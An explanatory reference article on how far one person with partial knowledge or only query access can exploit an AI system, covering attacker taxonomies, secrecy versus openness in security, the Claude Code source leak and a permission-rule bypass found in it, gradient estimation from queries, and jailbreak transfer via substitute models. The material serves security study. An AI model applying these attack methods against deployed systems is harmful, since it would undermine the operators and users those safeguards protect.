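# Can one person exploit an AI system while knowing only part of how it works?

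## What counts as partial knowledge, and what counts as access?

In computer security, an artificial intelligence (AI) system includes the trained model, the data it learned from, the software that gives it inputs and acts on its outputs, and the accounts and machines that keep it running. Different people know different parts of the system. The firm that trained the model may never see the documents that a buyer connects to it, the programmer who wrote the email function may know nothing about the training, and a member of the public sees only a chat window.

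A weakness is a property of a system that someone could use to make it do what its operator, the company or person that runs it, forbids. An exploit is a working method that uses a weakness to produce a particular effect. Many people can know of a weakness for which nobody has an exploit. How much one person must know or reach to turn a weakness into an exploit depends on what "know" and "reach" mean, and writers on the subject use both words loosely.

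### The parts of a deployed system

The weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. For most commercial models, only some of the developer's engineers and the administrators of the machines that store the weights can read them. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download and read, but this doesn't let people alter the copy that a particular company is running.

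Developers produce a model's weights using training data and training code. The developers of large models take much of their data from the public internet, so a stranger can sometimes add to a dataset without ever seeing it. Training code normally stays with the developer's staff, but it relies on third-party libraries. These are often open source, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). Anyone can read an open-source library, and volunteers can propose changes to it.

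The surrounding software is the code that feeds a model its inputs, connects it to tools and enforces permissions. The operator's programmers write it, and customers do not see it. Vassilev, in a NIST presentation on chatbots in companies, shows it as an orchestration library, meaning code that passes messages between the model and everything else. Documents, a database and the web supply the model with material, and other functions call outside programs, perform calculations and generate email. Such systems are called agents if they also plan over several steps and keep a memory. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*. About 66% of the papers dealt with attacks through the model's inputs, and only 4.7% with weaknesses in how the agent acts, such as misuse of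 its tools. There is therefore little published evidence about the stage at which a bad output leads to a sent message or a deleted file.

The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's text. The operator's staff write it and can change it in minutes. Users do not normally see it, but the model processes it together with their text. The last part is the accounts and machines, meaning the logins, access keys and servers that administrators control. NIST leaves attacks on these to older cybersecurity taxonomies. That division is sensible for a document, but an attacker has no reason to keep to one kind of attack.

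Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) describe versions that hide the instructions in an image or a sound recording. Data poisoning means inserting chosen examples into training data to change what a model learns. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a photograph. Poisoned data can plant a backdoor, but NIST points out that the attacker must then influence both the training data, to tie the behaviour to the trigger, and the finished system's inputs, to present the trigger.

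### Knowing, reading and altering

A person can understand how part of an AI system works without being able to read it, and can send it input or alter it without understanding it. A student with a good textbook knows how spam filters learn but cannot inspect any particular company's filter. A thief with an old backup can read a model's weights but cannot change the model in service. Someone paid to label training images changes what a model learns and may know nothing else about it. The user of a chat service can send the model almost anything but sees only the replies.

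NIST's taxonomy of attacks on predictive models lists the attacker's capabilities separately from the attacker's knowledge. The capabilities include control over part of the training data, the model's parameters (weights), the inputs at the time of use, and the source code. They also include query access, the ability to send a system inputs and observe its outputs. A sixth entry covers whether someone who inserts training examples can also choose their labels. NIST adds that someone who can read the data, code or parameters but not modify them may still gain a great deal, because the strongest attacks depend on knowledge of the system's internals.

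An older framework, from *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014), makes the same separation. Support vector machines are classifiers that separate two classes, such as harmless and malicious files, with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The framework describes an attacker's capability by whether they can alter the training data or only the inputs at the time of use, how many examples they can change, and which features of each example they can change.

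Other papers do not separate knowledge from access. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) defines the attacker's knowledge by degrees of access to the victim's model, code and datasets, and then gives knowledge of the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections) as an example of partial access. The distinction matters in practice because a company can revoke access by closing an account or withdrawing a permission, but it cannot take back knowledge of the architecture from someone who learned it at a conference talk.

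### Why three labels are too few

The usual vocabulary has three terms. A white-box attacker knows everything about the target, a grey-box attacker knows some of it, and a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Authors disagree about where the borders run. Consider an attacker who holds a model's weights but has never seen its training data. NIST places this person in the grey box, since its white-box attacker also knows the training data. Biggio and colleagues treat the same position as perfect knowledge. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, use "white-box" for possession of the parameters. (SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge", the name that security researchers give to surveys of this type.)

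The grey-box category is also too broad. NIST's examples include someone who knows the architecture but not the parameters, someone who knows the parameters but not the training data, and someone who has data similar to the training data and knows how the system converts raw objects into numbers. These people could not all carry out the same attacks.

Even the term "black-box" can mislead. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use a model's explanations of its own outputs, discusses a service that hides its parameters but returns gradients with its answers. A gradient shows how the output would shift if each part of the input changed slightly, and it can reveal far more about the model than the answer alone. Calling this service black-box therefore understates what an attacker can learn, but it isn't white-box either, because the attacker doesn't have the parameters. The survey instead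 describes each attack by six entries: its goal, the attacker's knowledge of the model, the form of the model's output, how the attacker obtains explanations, any other data the attacker holds, and the number of queries available, including whether later queries can build on earlier answers.

*SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attackers who help one another, also uses separate scales. One measures how many queries the attacker can make: none, one, a fixed number or an unlimited number. Another measures how far the attacker's own data overlap with the training data. The survey also distinguishes whether the model returns only its final answer, its few most likely answers, or a probability for every possible answer.

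The labels also distort the picture of what researchers have studied. Jain and colleagues classified 65 works on models that handle images, sound or video as well as text: 36 assumed a black-box attacker, 16 a white-box attacker, 4 a grey-box attacker, and 9 mixed several levels. These figures may well understate how often researchers study partial knowledge, if the habits that Fenaux and Kerschbaum found among attacks on image classifiers are general. Many of those attacks rely on transfer, the success of an attack prepared on one model against a different model. The attacker builds a substitute model, develops the attack on it, and then uses the result against the hidden target. In most of the transfer attacks whose results Fenaux and Kerschbaum studied, the attacker trained the substitute with the target's own training procedure, which the papers assumed without saying so. One influential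 paper, which they use as a worked example, describes a test as black-box although the attacker has substantial partial knowledge: the target's architecture, its training data and its exact training procedure.

### Five components and a partial ordering

Biggio and colleagues replace the single label with five components, each of which an attacker may know fully, partly or not at all:

- the training set;
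- the feature representation, meaning the way the system turns a real object such as an email into numbers;
- the learning algorithm and the type of decision rule it produces;
- the parameters that the classifier has learned;
- feedback from the classifier in service, such as the labels it gives to chosen samples.

Their "limited knowledge" attacker, for example, knows which properties of a file a malicious-PDF filter counts and which learning algorithm it uses, but has neither the learned parameters nor the training set. The attacker collects other files, trains a substitute classifier on them and develops the attack against it. The five components suit a classifier, but a list for a modern assistant must also include things such as the system prompt and the permissions of an email tool.

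Fenaux and Kerschbaum sort an attacker's information into four categories (model, data, training and defence) and order the items within each by a relation they call domination. One kind of information dominates another if anyone who holds the first can work out the second from it, with a feasible amount of computing and no outside help. In the basic case, where the first source returns *x* for a query and the second would return *y*, the first dominates if some efficient procedure *f* gives *f*(*x*) = *y* for every query.

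In the model category, for example, parameters dominate the combination of architecture and scores, because anyone who has the parameters can run the model and read off both. A score is the number a classifier attaches to each possible answer. Architecture and scores don't always reveal the parameters. For a simple linear model, an attacker can make enough queries to set up equations and solve for the parameters. For a non-linear model, infinitely many parameter settings can fit any finite number of answers, so an attacker may get a good approximation without recovering the original.

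An attacker who sees a model's scores knows more than one who sees only its labels, because the label is just the answer with the highest score. The scores can't be recovered from the label, since two models can both label a picture a cat, one with near certainty and the other barely. Similarly, an attacker who knows the exact architecture knows more than one who has only a list of candidates that includes it, because the second attacker must guess which candidate is right.

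In the training category, knowing the full procedure dominates knowing any single fact about it, such as which measure of error it reduces. In the defence category, knowing a defence and its settings dominates knowing the defence alone, which dominates having a list of possible defences. Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 papers and report that none gave the attacker any information about defences, so that category is supported by little beyond theory.

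Some items can't be ranked against each other, so the ordering is only partial. For example, an attacker who knows the exact architecture knows how many layers the network has and how they connect, but not how this particular trained copy scores a given photograph. An attacker with query access to scores can see how it scores the photographs they send, but those scores generally don't determine the layers.

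The ordering also doesn't show how often an attack succeeds, which has to be measured. How useful an item is depends on what else the attacker has. In the attacks that Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared, training data added little for an attacker who already had the parameters but a great deal for one who did not. An attacker can also gain knowledge along the way. Duddu and colleagues build part of their framework on the fact that one attack can produce what a second requires, such as a substitute model or an estimate of what the training data contained. They have two cooperating people in mind, but one patient person could carry out both attacks.

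### Four conditions for using a weakness

Knowledge and access do not by themselves amount to an exploit. The four conditions below are this reference's own summary and not a published standard. To use a weakness, a person must:

1. know or guess that it exists;
2. get input to the weak part, directly or through something that the part reads;
3. be able to tell whether the attempt worked, or not need to;
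4. obtain an effect that matters, such as a disclosure, a payment or a changed record.

A guess can satisfy the first condition when many systems share a component with a known fault. The second requires access, which can be as indirect as a web page that a model later reads. Query access often satisfies the third, because the reply shows what happened. Spammers meet it another way, by sending so many messages that they don't need to know which ones a filter stopped. The fourth depends mostly on the surrounding software. A model that produces a forbidden sentence in a private chat embarrasses its operator at most, but the same lapse in a model that can move money could do more serious harm.

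### Four people who might try

Surveys of attacks commonly begin by dividing adversaries into internal and external ones. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy-enhancing technologies, does the same. Duddu and colleagues distinguish eight roles: data owner, data provider, code provider, model provider, model trainer, model owner, service provider and client. Four positions are enough for a question about one person acting alone.

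An outsider has no account or agreement with the operator. A customer has an ordinary account and can query the system and often upload files. A contributor or supplier provides something that the operator builds into the system, such as training examples, a code library or a finished model. An employee has an internal account, and what it gives access to depends on the job and on how carefully the employer grants permissions.

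People can move between these positions without noticing. An outsider becomes a data provider when their web page ends up in a training set, even though nobody agreed to it. Closeness to a system is also a poor indicator of how well someone understands it. An outside researcher who has downloaded a published model may understand it far better than the employee who writes its system prompt.

### An example: the support assistant

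Suppose a company selling kitchen appliances runs a support assistant. The company bought a finished model from a vendor and runs its copy on its own servers. Software written by the company's engineers passes each question to the model along with the system prompt and passages from private documents, such as repair manuals, order records and internal notes on refunds. The software also lets the model send messages through an email tool. The assistant answers customers on the website and reads any email sent to the support address. This layout is close to the one in Vassilev's presentation.

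Four people are interested in the system. The outsider can write to the support address. The customer has a login. The contributor is an independent developer who maintains a free library that the company uses to turn attachments into plain text. The employee is an engineer who maintains the email tool.

| Part | Outsider | Customer | Contributor | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Cannot read them | Cannot read them | Cannot read them | Cannot open the file, but can query the model freely in testing |
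| Training data and training code | Sees neither; may have public pages in the data | Same as the outsider | Same as the outsider | Knows only what the vendor discloses |
| Surrounding software | Sees none of it; sends it email | Sees none of it; sends it chat messages and files | Reads and alters one library; sees nothing else | Reads all of it and can propose changes |
| System prompt | Cannot read it | Cannot read it; own text follows it | Cannot read it | Reads it and can propose changes |
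| Private documents | No direct access | Sees own order records in the assistant's answers | No direct access, but the library handles incoming attachments | Reads the manuals and a test set of orders |
| Email tool | Can receive its messages | Can receive its messages | Does not know that it exists | Reads its code and can propose changes |
| Accounts and machines | None | One customer account | No account, but the library runs on the company's servers | A staff account without administrator rights |

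None of the four knows the whole system. The engineer comes closest but cannot read the weights, which makes this a grey-box position under NIST's definitions. The contributor is also in a grey-box position, knowing one library perfectly and almost nothing else. But the contributor has an advantage over the engineer if the company installs updates to the library automatically, because a change to the library then reaches the servers without a colleague's approval.

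The outsider looks weakest and may not even get a reply to learn from, but an email from the outsider reaches the model, which can access the private documents and the email tool. To attempt a prompt injection, the outsider would have to guess that a model reads the mailbox, which is not hard to guess about a support address in 2026. The result would then depend on choices the outsider cannot see, such as whether the software lets a stranger's message call up order records and whether a staff member approves outgoing mail.

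## Does keeping the code secret protect the system?

The appliance company hides most of its support assistant from customers and other outsiders. Someone who can't read the surrounding software has to guess how it works, which takes time. But the secrecy also shuts out strangers who might have noticed and reported a mistake in the code. People who design secure systems have disagreed for more than a century about which effect matters more, and the dispute began with military ciphers.

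### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. Armies had begun to send many messages by telegraph, and units in the field sometimes lost their codebooks to the enemy. Kerckhoffs required that a cipher should not depend on secrecy and that its capture should cause no trouble. Petitcolas's encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives the modern form, which says that a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and that its designers should treat everything else, including the method, as public. In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system".

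*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) describes a simple cipher that replaces each letter with a number, counting through the alphabet from an agreed starting letter. The counting is the method, and the starting letter is the key. This cipher is useless against anyone who knows the method, because there are only 26 keys to try. A modern cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, far too many for any computer to try, so its designers can publish the method and invite strangers to attack it.

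The arrangement works because a key is small and easy to replace. If a spy copies it, the correspondents agree on another, and the copy is useless for later messages. If they had relied on a secret method instead, everyone who used it would need a new cipher and new equipment. Kerckhoffs also required that correspondents be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they liked.

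The principle is a rule about what designers should assume about the enemy, so they can follow it without publishing anything. Governments keep some of their ciphers secret as an additional obstacle.

### Can any part of an AI system serve as the key?

A secret can protect a system as a key does only if its owner can replace it easily, the replacement makes the old secret useless, and people can't work it out just by using the system. The hidden parts of an AI system meet these conditions poorly.

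If someone steals a model's weights, the developer can't replace them the way a bank replaces a stolen password, because doing so is too expensive. Changing the weights substantially requires more training, and every server that runs the model then needs a new copy of a very large file. Even then, an attack prepared on the stolen copy may also work on the new model, particularly if the developer trained both on similar data. Developers still have good commercial reasons to guard their weights.

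The system prompt is short and easy to rewrite, but users can sometimes get the model to repeat it, and rewriting it does little to undo the damage. Suppose the appliance company's prompt tells the model never to discuss internal refund limits, and a customer finds a way of asking that gets round the instruction. Rewording the instruction may or may not stop that customer, and nobody can tell without trying. By contrast, a new cipher key chosen at random has no connection to the old one.

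Filters, the separate programs that block forbidden inputs or outputs, have a similar problem. The operator can replace a filter, but the new one has to let through nearly all the same legitimate messages and block nearly all the same forbidden ones, so it will make most of the same decisions, including some of the same mistakes. Customers can also learn about a filter by seeing which of their messages it blocks.

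Only the passwords and access keys to accounts and machines behave like a cipher's key, in that an administrator can cancel a stolen one and issue another. They keep strangers out of the servers, but they don't stop a customer from attacking the assistant through the chat window, because the company has already given that customer permission to send messages. Unlike a cipher, which separates the people who may read a message from those who may not, a support assistant has to accept text from everybody and still behave properly.

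An operator who follows Kerckhoffs's principle would therefore choose important restrictions that still work when an attacker knows them. If the email tool can send messages only to the address on the customer's account, an attacker who reads the whole rule gains nothing from it. This assumes the rule works as intended. Whether secrecy makes mistakes in such rules more or less dangerous is a separate question.

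### Anderson's equivalence argument

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, argued in 2002 that, under ideal conditions, keeping the code secret makes no difference to a system's security. His later, fuller version of the argument, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, treats a system as open or closed according to how hard it is to find and fix its weaknesses. Hiding the source code makes a system more closed, and so does a law against reporting faults.

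The argument starts from the way testing improves large programs. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first and the rarer ones later. Suppose that a particular fault has a small probability *ε* of showing itself in any one random test. The chance that it survives *t* tests is then about e^(−*εt*). To get *E*, the rate of failure in the next test, multiply each fault's *ε* by its chance of having survived and add up the results:

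*E* = Σ *ε*ᵢ e^(−*ε*ᵢ*t*) ≈ *K*/*t*

*K* is a constant that depends on the initial quality of the code, and better code has a lower *K*. The approximation works because after *t* tests the common faults are gone, and the very rare ones rarely cause failures. Most of the remaining failures come from faults with an *ε* near 1/*t*. If each tenfold range of rarity contains roughly the same number of faults, the sum comes to *K*/*t*. Improvement is slow because halving the failure rate requires doubling the total amount of testing.

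Now suppose secrecy makes every tester *λ* times slower. After *t* slow tests, the program has had only as much useful testing as *t*/*λ* fast ones would provide. More faults remain, so a fast tester would find them at a rate of *K*/(*t*/*λ*), or *λK*/*t*. But an attacker who is also slow finds them *λ* times less often, so the *λ* cancels and the rate is *K*/*t* again.

The sum in Anderson's main text omits the factor *ε*, so it counts the surviving faults rather than the failures they cause, and the version for slower testers does not lead to the result beside it. The form above is the correct one from his appendix, and his conclusion holds.

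For example, suppose a program has *K* = 5, its defenders have tested it 10,000 times, and secrecy makes anyone without the source code ten times slower.

| Who can read the code | Useful testing by defenders | Attacker's chance of hitting a fault per test |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 tests | 1 in 2,000 |
| Neither testers nor attackers | 1,000 tests | 1 in 2,000 |
| Defenders only | 10,000 tests | 1 in 20,000 |
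| Neither at first, then everyone after a leak | 1,000 tests | 1 in 200 on the first day |

The equivalence is between the top two rows. In the third, the company's own staff can read the code but attackers cannot, and secrecy gives the defenders a tenfold advantage. Anderson sets this case aside, although it sounds like a software company's normal position, because outsiders soon do most of the testing. Even if staff with the source code were a hundred times faster, fifty of them would only match 5,000 outsiders, and a popular product can have tens of thousands of people trying out early versions.

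That is plausible for an operating system. It is much less plausible for the appliance company, whose customers want to know about a broken oven and have no interest in testing the assistant. Only the company's engineers are likely to look for faults, and secrecy might well help them, provided they do look.

The last row shows a program that relied on secrecy and then lost it. Attackers speed up at once, while the program still contains the faults that slow testing missed. In the example, the defenders need another 9,000 tests at full speed to get back to 1 in 2,000, and the formula implies that they will find and fix about a dozen faults on the way (5 × ln 10 ≈ 11.5). Anderson similarly argues that if a vendor gave outside testers the source, reliability would drop at first and soon recover, but the vendor's staff would have many more faults to fix.

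### When the two effects do not cancel

The equivalence assumes many independent faults, which people discover at random and fix immediately. Most of Anderson's paper is about what happens when these assumptions fail.

Openness helps attackers immediately, but defenders benefit only once they have installed a repair, and repairs are often slow. Anderson cites a study which found that IBM fixed faults in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Customers also delay installing updates, because an update might break something they depend on. When Anderson was writing, most network attacks used weaknesses for which a repair already existed.

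*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on software weaknesses after full public disclosure with attacks after limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of an early first attack. A post on an LSE (London School of Economics) blog, apparently about the same research, adds that the total number of attacks was about the same either way. Attacks started and ended sooner under full disclosure, which the researchers attributed to faster countermeasures. The study covers announcements of particular weaknesses, not the publication of source code, but it fits Anderson's account, in which attackers gain an early advantage that defenders later make up.

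Faults may also be related to one another. Banks had used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about twenty years, but few people outside the payments industry had taken any interest in them, so the lack of published attacks was little evidence that they were secure. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many similar ones soon followed, and Anderson describes the technology as largely ineffective afterwards.

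Secrecy is more useful when a program has a very large number of rare faults. Anderson imagines a program with a million faults, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker looking for any fault will need about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will remove about 1,000 faults, and so has roughly a one in a thousand chance of finding the one the attacker found. If secrecy makes both sides ten times slower, the defender loses little, because testing barely improves this program, but the attacker now needs 10,000 hours. The slowdown, *λ*, therefore no longer cancels. Language models may be closer to this case than ordinary programs are, since people can phrase the same forbidden request in an enormous number of ways. If so, hiding details of a model's defences gives defenders time that searching for individual failures would not.

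Anderson's other conditions concern people. Programmers may write more carefully if they know that strangers will read their code, which lowers *K*. Paid testers are often worse at finding weaknesses than people who want to break the product. Source code also shows an attacker which parts are new, and new code contains most of the faults. Companies sometimes leave a fault unfixed until publicity forces them to act. Anderson's group warned one vendor in advance, and the vendor spent the whole grace period arguing about which department was to blame.

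Some of these conditions favor secrecy and others favor openness, and Anderson says that only data can show which matter most. His own comparison of Windows and Linux shows how hard that is to determine. Each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and so, in the simple model, should have been more reliable by the same factor. He infers that Linux made up the gap through better code or more effective testing, but we can't tell which from the figures.

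### Swire's account of first attacks and repeated attacks

Military planners think that secrecy is essential, while many programmers say there is no security through obscurity. Peter Swire, an American law professor and the Clinton administration's former chief counsellor for privacy, explains the disagreement from the attacker's side in a 2001 draft. He uses the example of a pit covered in leaves. The pit works well against an intruder who has never been there. It works badly if the intruder survives and comes back, and worse if the intruder tells others where it is.

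Secrecy is therefore most useful when an attacker gets one attempt, learns little from it and cannot pass on what they learned. People attacking software can usually try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they find. Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. An attacker with a single copy would be taking a serious risk, but one with plenty of copies can try all twelve and post the answer online.

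The security researcher Dave Aitel thought even this gave secrecy too much credit. In a mailing-list exchange with Swire (Aitel, 2004, *Security & Obscurity*), he objected that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary and would never need more than one copy. Swire replied that this fails when the software runs on someone else's system and the attacker doesn't have continuous access. Aitel's objection applies to an AI tool installed on a customer's laptop, since the customer can restart it, take it apart and experiment in private. Swire's reply applies more to a model on the operator's servers, where the operator can count queries, notice odd ones and close the account. That advantage is limited if the attacker can open another account in two minutes.

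Changing a defence can put a repeat attacker back in the position of a first-time attacker. Moving hidden pits every night makes yesterday's map useless, and so does replacing passwords or cipher keys for what an attacker has learned about them. Swire also makes an exception for surveillance, because an intruder may never notice a hidden camera, whereas one who falls into a pit learns where it is. The operator of an AI system therefore has a good reason to hide how it detects suspicious accounts, even if it publishes everything else.

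Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) classifies cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. In the "open source" case it mainly helps defenders, and in the "military" case it mainly helps attackers. In the "information sharing" case it helps both substantially, and in the "public domain" case, where the information is already public, it makes little difference to either. Secrecy suits an organisation that knows who its defenders are and can order them to install a repair. Disclosure is more useful when many separate users need the repair and nobody can reach them without also reaching the attackers.

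By this reasoning, the appliance company should keep its email tool's code private, because there is only one copy and the company's own engineers maintain it and can repair it without telling anyone. The same reasoning does not apply to a program that thousands of other companies install.

### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code is a coding assistant from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It runs on a programmer's computer, where it can edit files and run commands, and sends requests to a model on remote servers. Users can set rules about which commands it may run. Until March 2026, Anthropic distributed the program without its original source code.

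On 31 March, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, and accidentally included a source map, a debugging file that connects the compressed code a computer runs to the readable code programmers wrote. AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026), a developer's account from the same day, puts the exposed code at 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. The security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file within hours and posted a link to it. Anthropic blamed "human error in release packaging" and denied a security breach. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the company had accidentally revealed an unreleased model, Mythos, only days before.

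The leak exposed the software around the model. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026) notes that the leak did not include the model's weights, training data, customer data or credentials. Readers could see how the program handles inputs and enforces permissions, but they could not run a copy of Claude. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium told SecurityWeek that the code was an "operational blueprint" but not a foolproof guide to exploiting the product.

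Anthropic withdrew the package and sent more than 8,000 copyright takedown requests, with limited success. Developers translated the code into other programming languages, and according to IBTimes UK's *More Open Than OpenAI* (2026), people were sharing so many copies that nobody could realistically erase it. Anthropic could repair any faults that the code revealed, but it could not make the old code useless in the way that replacing a key makes the old key useless.

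Two days after the leak, on 2 April, the security company Adversa AI reported in *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026) that a limit on how Claude Code checked long commands left some of the user's rules unapplied. On 4 April, Adversa added that Anthropic had "seemingly fixed" the problem in version 2.1.90. VPNCentral's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* also reports that Anthropic shipped a fix and that the weakness affected older versions.

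### What the leak changed

Adversa's finding came from the leaked code. Its report cites particular lines of the source, an internal Anthropic ticket and a programmer's comment explaining why the limit seemed safe. Salmon (2026), in *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows*, also says researchers found the limit by examining the leaked code. Someone testing the program from outside would not have had the ticket or the comment, and might never have thought to look for the limit.

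Someone might still have found the weakness without the leak, because its effect was visible to users. In Adversa's demonstration, the program displayed a notice that it could not fully check the command and asked whether to continue. A patient tester, or a customer by chance, might have seen the same notice and wondered what it meant.

The program was not fully closed before 31 March either. *Claude Code source leak reveals how much info Anthropic can hoover up* (2026) says that details of the source had circulated for many months among people who had reverse-engineered the program, working backwards from the version Anthropic shipped. Anderson had described this possibility in the first version of his argument, *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, where he observes that people can partly inspect the code a computer runs, although they may find it difficult to repair. In his model,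 the leak reduced *λ* for a program that outsiders could already study slowly. Anthropic's secrecy had added hours of work for each reader, who could avoid that work by waiting for someone else to publish the results.

There is less evidence about earlier weaknesses. SecurityWeek's article links to a story about Claude Code flaws that exposed developers' devices to "silent hacking", but the link is undated, so it doesn't show that outsiders found those flaws before 31 March. A proper comparison would need to count the weaknesses people found in the months before and after the leak, and how many people were looking.

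The leak brought publicity as well as source code, so it is hard to tell how much the code itself helped. AkitaOnRails describes thousands of developers picking the code apart within hours, and the same crowd might also have found something if they had spent two days attacking the compressed version. Adversa, which used an AI agent in its research, argues that obscurity protects even less because such agents can analyse 500,000 lines in minutes. That is a reasonable guess, but the same agents could also help people understand compressed code, which would make a leak matter less.

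Adversa presents the case as a violation of Kerckhoffs's principle, because a secure system should stay secure after its code is published and this one did not. The weakness was in the product before anyone published the code, and secrecy had neither removed it nor prompted Anthropic to remove it. But Adversa's evidence doesn't fully support its claim that secrecy "was never security". The report doesn't show that an attacker had found the weakness earlier, so secrecy may have given some protection until the code was published.

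Anderson's model explains the timing better. It predicts a bad period just after a closed program becomes open, and a serious report arrived in two days. It also correctly predicts that defenders will benefit from the same access. Adversa found that the leaked source already contained a newer version of the check without this fault, which Anthropic had not switched on for the public. Outsiders could therefore suggest a specific repair, and Anthropic released one within days. On Swire's grid, this is information sharing, which substantially helps both attackers and defenders. One incident can't show whether the gains and losses were equal, and embarrassment may have contributed as much to the fast repair as the source code did.

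Adversa's report also gives no sign that a criminal used the weakness. It describes the company's own tests and names no victim. In those tests the user still had to approve the command, although Adversa warns that some automated installations approve such requests without involving a person. The model refused some obviously malicious commands. That helps, but Adversa points out that it is unreliable because a better disguise might have got past the model.

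Criminals did find a use for the leak that required no understanding of the code. By 3 April they were exploiting public interest in it to spread malware, including Vidar, which steals passwords and other stored data, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals route their internet traffic through a victim's computer. Bischoping had warned of a similar threat from imitations of Claude Code that install malware or collect credentials. Such an attacker needs to know only that many people want to see the leaked program and that some will download it from a stranger.

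## What can an outsider do by sending inputs and watching outputs?

Most people who attack an AI system never see a leaked copy of its code, let alone its weights. They usually have only query access. For example, a customer of the appliance company can ask the support assistant a thousand questions, and each reply reveals a little about a model the customer can't inspect. "Outsider" here means anyone outside the company, including customers with ordinary accounts.

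Jain and colleagues name two ways to attack a model whose gradients are hidden. The attacker can query the target and use its outputs to work out which changes to the input help, or can prepare the attack on another model and hope it transfers. Both are easiest to understand with image classifiers, where researchers have also measured them longest.

### Estimating a gradient from answers

Suppose a classifier takes a photograph *x*, which is a long list of brightness values, and returns a score *f*(*x*), the probability that the picture shows a cat. An attacker wants to alter the photograph slightly so that the classifier no longer sees a cat. The gradient shows which changes lower the score fastest. Someone who has the weights can calculate it directly, and someone with query access can estimate it by changing the picture a little in opposite directions and comparing the scores:

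slope along *u* ≈ (*f*(*x* + *δu*) − *f*(*x* − *δu*)) / 2*δ*

Here *u* is a direction, a list of how much to change each brightness value, and *δ* is a small step. Suppose *u* changes a single pixel, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and *δ* is 0.01. The classifier returns a cat score of 0.803 for the brighter version and 0.797 for the darker one. The estimated slope is (0.803 − 0.797) / 0.02 = 0.3, so darkening the pixel by 0.1 should lower the cat score by about 0.03.

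That took two queries for one brightness value. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, so a complete estimate would take about 300,000 queries. Attackers rarely need one. They can choose a *u* that changes the whole picture in a random pattern, keep the change if the score falls, and then try another pattern.

If the classifier returns only a label, both versions of the picture come back as "cat" and the difference is zero. Small changes leave the label the same for almost any picture, so the attacker must first find a place where it changes. One way is to blend the cat picture with a dog picture and repeatedly halve the interval in which the label switches. Ten queries locate the switch to within about a thousandth of the distance between the pictures. From there the attacker can test small changes, but learns from each answer only which side of the boundary the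 new picture is on. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, while a score with three decimal places can carry nearly ten. Hiding the scores therefore slows the attack but doesn't make it impossible.

The method is harder to use on language models because an attacker can't change a word by a small numerical amount, and the same prompt can produce different replies. Attackers who can see only text usually try several wordings, read the replies, and revise the wording that came closest to getting the reply they want.

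### Borrowing a substitute model

An attacker can develop an attack on a substitute model and then use it on the target, which takes few queries to the target or none. The substitute can be a published model or one the attacker trains on similar data. Because the attacker has the substitute's weights, they can calculate gradients exactly and make as many attempts as their computer allows, without an operator watching. They could also train the substitute on the target's own answers, which is a form of copying the model.

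The method works because models trained on similar data tend to learn similar patterns, including some that people can't see. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier explanations from image research. One is that different models learn the same "non-robust features", patterns that predict the right answer in ordinary pictures but that a tiny alteration can reverse. If two classifiers both rely on a faint texture in fur, for example, an alteration that removes it will fool both. Other researchers stress how complex the models are and how closely their gradients agree.

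A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer forbids. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested whether jailbreaks that worked on one language model also worked on another, using 20 published models from three families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. The researchers also measured how similarly each pair of models represents text internally, by checking whether both place the same prompts close together. No highly similar pair shared only a few weaknesses, though some dissimilar pairs shared many. An attacker who knows which published model a company started from therefore has a good substitute for testing jailbreaks, but one who knows nothing about the target can't tell in advance how good a substitute is.

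Whether an attack transfers also depends on which model the attacker starts with. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), the largest published model was much less vulnerable to attacks found on smaller or different models. The study recommends using larger published models as substitutes, but these need more expensive computers.

### Image classifiers: success by level of knowledge

Fenaux and Kerschbaum's survey, *SoK*, collects success rates from published attacks, including results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The figures below are averages for classifiers without special defences. An attack succeeds when the classifier gives a wrong label.

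| What the attacker had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 99.5% |
| Scores only | 98.5% |
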